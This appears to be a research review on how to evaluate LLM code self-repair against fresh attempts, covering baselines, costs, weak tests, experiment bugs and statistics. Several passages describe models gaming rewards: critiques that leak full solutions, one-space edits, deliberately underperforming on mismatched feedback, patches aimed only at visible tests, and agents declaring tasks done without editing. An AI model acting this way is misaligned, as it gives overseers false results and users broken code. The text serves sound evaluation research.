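Training can reward a model for locating a planted bug, since the trainer knows which line is wrong and can check the answer automatically. But current frontier models already find nearly all such bugs in short programs, and real bugs can often be fixed in several places. Training could instead let the model resume from just before the step it blames, as Samanta and colleagues did with reasoning, and reward it only if this works better than resuming from a random step. The comparison should also include fresh attempts, because a model that always blamed the first step would do no better than starting over.

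CTRL, a 2025 method, trains one model to write critiques and rewards it when a second model uses them to produce a correct program. Critiques therefore have to be useful, not just plausible, but one that contains the full solution can earn the same reward as one that identifies the fault. Banning code from critiques would help, although a model can also describe a complete solution in words. A stricter check would test whether the critique leads to a small correction of the failed program, or whether it works just as well when the second model never sees that program, which would suggest that the critique supplies a solution rather than a diagnosis.

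A reward for small edits must also require the code to pass hidden tests, or a model could earn it by changing one space. Even then, the reward may teach tidiness more than diagnosis, since GPT-5.5 made smaller edits when simply asked to. It would also penalize a model that correctly recognizes that its whole algorithm is too slow and replaces it.

**Dependence on the feedback.** One possible reward, based on the last row of the two-policy table, is the pass rate with true feedback minus the pass rate with feedback from another program. The resampler would earn 0 and the diagnoser 0.5. But a model could raise this reward by doing badly on purpose whenever the feedback didn't match its program, even though a user would still want working code.

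It is probably safer to reward correct programs in both cases, as COBALT did with false feedback, and to use the difference only as a measurement. Under that reward, the best policy is to use true feedback and notice when feedback is false. A model that ignores all feedback can still earn part of the reward, so the measurement has to come from tasks held out from training.

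## Which evaluation mistakes produce a false answer?

The most common mistake is comparing self-repair with the wrong baseline. Repair looks too weak compared with a model's average pass rate and too strong compared with a model that never retries. Weak tests, bugs in the experimenters' own software and misused statistics can also reverse a result. Most of the measured examples come from small or older models, but the mistakes are in the experiments, so they can distort results for frontier models too.

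### Failed tasks are harder than average

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of passing each task in one half of a set and never passes the rest, so its average pass rate is 30%. After one attempt at each of 100 tasks, it has failed about 70, of which it could solve 20. A fresh retry would solve about 12 of those 20, or 17% of the 70 failures. If self-repair fixes 25% of the failures, it does better than a fresh retry, even though it looks worse when compared with the average pass rate of 30%.

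Retrying only the failed tasks can also make useless help look effective. Retrying the 70 failures raises the total from 30 solved tasks to 42, but a second run of all 100 tasks would again solve about 30. Rerunning only the failures adds new passes without removing earlier passes that would have failed the second time. Luan and colleagues found that rerunning a task can also turn a success into a failure.

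Success rates can drop sharply when a model retries tasks it has already failed. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave agents 75 real bugs from Python projects. GPT-5.4 mini fixed the bug in 59.7% of its first attempts, but plain retries succeeded on only 29.8% of its failures. For the larger GPT-5.4, the figures were 81.1% and 43.5%. Repair should therefore be compared with fresh attempts on the same failed tasks.

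Comparing models' repair rates can also mislead when each model repairs its own failures. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Gemini 2.5 Flash repaired 72.7% of its failures on HumanEval and Gemini 2.5 Pro repaired 63.6%. Flash is not necessarily the better debugger, because Pro's failures may have been harder. A fair test would give both models the same failed programs.

### A fair win with the wrong explanation

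Feedback can fix more programs than fresh attempts at the same failures, even when the improvement doesn't come from diagnosis. In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (Aphale and Singh, 2026), Qwen2.5-Coder 7B wrote programs for a simulated robot arm that lifts and stacks cubes. After a failure, a fixed rule identified the type of failure and added short instructions to the prompt, such as to grasp an object before lifting it. The model then wrote a new program without seeing the old one. The table shows how many of 252 failures it recovered from within five retries.

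| Added to the prompt | Recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh attempt) | 68.3% |
| Instructions for this type of failure | 85.3% |
| Instructions for a different type of failure | 86.1% |
| The same instructions for every failure of a task | 86.1% |

The gain probably came from general advice about the task, because instructions for the wrong type of failure worked just as well. Without that comparison, the first two rows would look like good evidence that the model used a diagnosis. Matching the instructions to the failure could still have helped by up to about 5 points. On 700 new scenes, giving the advice from the start raised first-attempt success from 19.3% to 36.9%, although the prompt with the advice also worded the basic instruction differently.

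Ye and colleagues found another possible explanation for such gains. Adding the transcript of the failed attempt raised GPT-5.4 mini's retry success from 29.8% to 39.2%, a difference that was not statistically clear. Without the transcript, the agent never edited a source file in 30.9% of retries, often declaring the task done instead. With it, that share fell to 13.8%. Among retries that edited a file changed by the real fix, success rates were nearly the same, at 44.3% without the transcript and 46.4% with it. The transcript may therefore have helped mostly by getting the agent to attempt a fix. Announcing the failure alone didn't reliably get the agent to try, and in a separate run the transcript beat a bare notice by 12.2 points.

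### Temperature and the unit of cost

At temperature 0, a model that gets the same prompt usually writes the same program. Verma found that every retry was identical, so eight fresh attempts were no better than one. Self-repair has an advantage in such a test because its prompt changes after each failure. It is also a mistake to compare repair at temperature 0 with fresh attempts at 0.8, as Arimbur did, because temperature alone could explain the difference.

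Using the same temperature for both methods makes the comparison fair, but the result may not hold at other temperatures. In one of Aphale and Singh's extra tests, at temperature 0.2 with the objects shifted, the robot instructions scored 19.6 points lower than fresh attempts.

The meaning of "equal cost" also depends on what the researchers count. Suppose a task description takes 200 tokens, a program 300 and an error message 100. Five fresh attempts use 1,000 prompt tokens and 1,500 output tokens. In a repair loop, the prompt for each of the four retries contains the task description, the previous program and its error message, which take 600 tokens, so five attempts use 2,600 prompt tokens and 1,500 output tokens. Both methods make the same number of attempts and produce the same amount of output, but the repair loop uses 4,100 tokens in total, enough for eight fresh attempts.

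İşcan matched the number of attempts in this way, but the prompts differed in length. They averaged about 1,480 characters when they included the failed program and test results, and 406 characters for fresh attempts. Prompt length, and not only content, might therefore explain some of the harm from showing the failed program.

Counting hidden reasoning can change a cost comparison even more. Arimbur ranks Gemini 2.5 Pro as the most cost-effective model for self-repair on HumanEval, but the ranking leaves out its thinking tokens. With those included, Pro used about 994,000 tokens. No model gained more than 17.1 points on this benchmark, so Pro used at least 58,000 tokens per point gained, compared with 10,800 for Llama 3.3 70B. For current reasoning models, a token budget that excludes thinking tokens is a poor measure of cost.

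### Tests that accept wrong programs

Retrying until the tests pass is only as reliable as the tests. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) measured how often wrong programs pass. They drew at least 200 samples per HumanEval task from models including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Code Llama. They accepted a program if it passed the original tests, and counted it as correct if it passed the much larger HumanEval+ test set.

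One task asks for the positive numbers in a list. Its original tests contained only whole numbers, so a program that wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers still passed. Weaker models wrote such programs more often.

Suppose each attempt is correct with probability *c*, and wrong but accepted with probability *w*. If the loop stops at the first accepted program, that program is correct with probability

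*c* / (*c* + *w*)

More attempts make it more likely that the loop accepts a program, but they don't change the share of accepted programs that are correct. If a strong model's single attempts are correct more often than a weak model's accepted programs, the weak model can't catch up, however many times it retries. Several of the models tested could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

Across a mix of tasks, accepted programs also get worse as the number of attempts grows. Suppose half the tasks are easy (*c* = 0.6, *w* = 0.02) and half are hard (*c* = 0.01, *w* = 0.04).

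| Attempts allowed | Tasks with an accepted program | Tasks solved correctly | Accepted programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.5% | 30.5% | 9% |
| 5 | 60.9% | 50.3% | 17% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 58.4% | 42% |

Easy tasks finish early, so most of the later passes come from hard tasks, where a program usually passes because the test is weak. Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern in real samples. When they set the penalty for a wrong program at four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they analysed, even with free computing.

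A repair loop that stops at the first pass has the same problem, and it never repairs a wrong program that has passed. It may also do worse than resampling, because a model that sees the failing test can write code to satisfy that test alone. Good diagnosis should raise *c* by more than it raises *w*, but a score based on the visible tests counts both as success. For instance, İşcan's fresh attempts would have scored higher than repair with test results if only the public tests had counted, but the two tied when hidden tests were included.

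Ye and colleagues checked GPT-5.4 mini's successful retries against each project's full test suite. The table shows the gain over a plain retry, in percentage points.

| Added to the retry | Tests for the bug only | Breaking no other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | +9.4 | +5.0 |
| Lesson written by the model | +7.2 | +7.2 |
| Digest of the test failures | +5.5 | +2.2 |
| Lesson and digest | +9.9 | +2.8 |

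The lesson moved from third place to first. Retries given the previous attempt's test output broke other tests more often, perhaps because the agent aimed its patch at the visible tests. But none of these gains is statistically clear, and some of the broken tests only checked formatting or speed. Excluding those tests, the lesson and the transcript are almost level, at +6.7 and +6.1.

### Bugs in the experiment's own software

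Jha found and fixed five defects in the software that compared editing a suspected span with editing a random span and with making a fresh attempt. Each defect had changed a measured result.

| Defect | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|
| The random span could be a comment, where an edit changes nothing | Weakened the placebo, which made the suspected span look better |
| When several lines tied as most suspicious, the code picked one by its order | Weakened edits to the suspected span |
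| The code didn't recognise the model's signal that it had filled the gap, which put unparseable text into 13.4% of suspected-span edits | Weakened edits to the suspected span |
| A fixed limit of five seconds per test, when one correct solution needed about 5.1 | Made results depend on how busy the computer was |
| Answers cut off at the length limit counted as wrong programs (78 of 160 for Qwen3.6 and 70 of 160 for Gemma on LiveCodeBench) | Put unfinished programs among the failures to repair |

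The defects did not all favour one side, so correcting only those that hurt the expected winner would have biased the result. In Jha's case, fresh attempts still won after all the corrections.

Verma caught four faults before they reached the results. Identical retries at temperature 0 would have made fresh attempts look useless. A length limit that affected only one condition would have made that condition look worse. Another fault removed the indentation at the start of extracted code, which can make a correct Python program fail. The software had also recorded scores for a model that wasn't available.

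Small errors in prompts and records can also produce a false answer. Aphale and Singh's original prompt referred to a repair plan even in the condition without one, so they wrote a neutral version for their main test. An early version of İşcan's analysis identified results only by task, not by model, so it merged 290 task-model pairs into 202.

### Testing a 3:40 split

The exact McNemar test shows how unlikely Jha's 3:40 split between edits to the suspected span and fresh attempts would be if the two methods were equally good. It treats each of the 43 discordant pairs as a fair coin toss and ignores all other programs. The chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is

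*p* = 2 × [C(43, 0) + C(43, 1) + C(43, 2) + C(43, 3)] / 2⁴³

= 2 × (1 + 43 + 903 + 12,341) / 2⁴³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁹

Researchers usually make several comparisons, and each one is another chance of a false alarm. With four independent tests at the usual threshold of 0.05 and no real effects, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. The Holm correction sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and multiplies the first of four by 4, the next by 3, and so on. No corrected value may be lower than the one before it. For Jha's four pooled comparisons, this gives:

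| Suspected-span edits against | Tests used to find the span | Split | *p* | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh attempts | Strong | 3:40 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Random-span edits | Strong | 11:1 | 0.006 | 0.019 |
| Fresh attempts | Public | 2:10 | 0.039 | 0.077 |
| Random-span edits | Public | 7:1 | 0.070 | 0.077 |

The 2:10 split would count as significant on its own but not as one of four tests.

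All of these tests assume that the pairs are independent. The 16 attempts at one program are not, because if the program is easy to fix, many of them tend to succeed. Jha's 2,832 suspected-span edits come from only 177 programs, so counting them as separate observations would greatly overstate the evidence. In the data from Ye and colleagues, retries of the same failure had a correlation of 0.40. With five retries per failure, the usual adjustment is to divide the number of retries by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.40 = 2.6, so their 905 retries provide about as much information as 350 independent ones.

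A *cluster bootstrap* handles this by resampling whole tasks, with all their attempts, and recalculating the difference each time. The spread of those differences gives an interval for the true effect. The same task can also appear once for each model, so the pooled 3:40 test somewhat overstates the certainty. But the two Qwen models each had a split of 1:19, and either split alone would be very unlikely by chance.

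Checking the results early can also mislead. Ye and colleagues planned from the start to run 75 tasks. After 46, the transcript had raised success by 18.6 points (corrected *p* = 0.007). On the remaining 29 it lowered success by 5.9 points, and the final estimate was a gain of 9.4 points (*p* = 0.24). If they had stopped at the first significant result, they would have reported about twice the final effect.

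A small study can also miss real diagnosis. Ye and colleagues estimate that reliably detecting a 7-point gain would take 106 to 210 tasks with failures, but their own study had 52. Adding tasks helps more than adding retries of the same ones. Finding enough tasks is harder with strong models because they fail on fewer of them. GPT-5.4 failed at least once on only 32 of the 75 tasks.

### A protocol for testing diagnosis

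1. Before the main run, choose the tasks, the main comparisons and the stopping point. Use enough hard tasks for the model to produce failures on at least a hundred of them.
2. Save the failed programs and give every condition the same ones. Remove failures caused by time limits, cut-off answers or faulty code extraction.
3. Retry each failure in five conditions: the task alone, the task with general advice, and the failed program with a bare notice, with true feedback or with feedback from another program. To test a location, also compare edits there with edits of the same size at a random place.
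4. Use the same model and the same temperature above 0 throughout, and repeat the test at a second temperature.
5. Record attempts, prompt tokens and output tokens, including thinking tokens. Report success at equal attempts and at equal total tokens.
6. Let the loop see only the public tests. Score the program it finally submits on hidden tests and on the project's existing test suite.
7. Run known correct and known wrong programs through the scoring software. For each condition, count the answers that are unparseable, cut off or unchanged.
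8. Compare the conditions task by task with an exact paired test, correct for the number of comparisons, and calculate intervals by resampling whole tasks.
9. Credit the feedback's content only if true feedback beats both the swapped feedback and the general advice. Recommend repair over resampling only if it also beats fresh attempts at equal cost.
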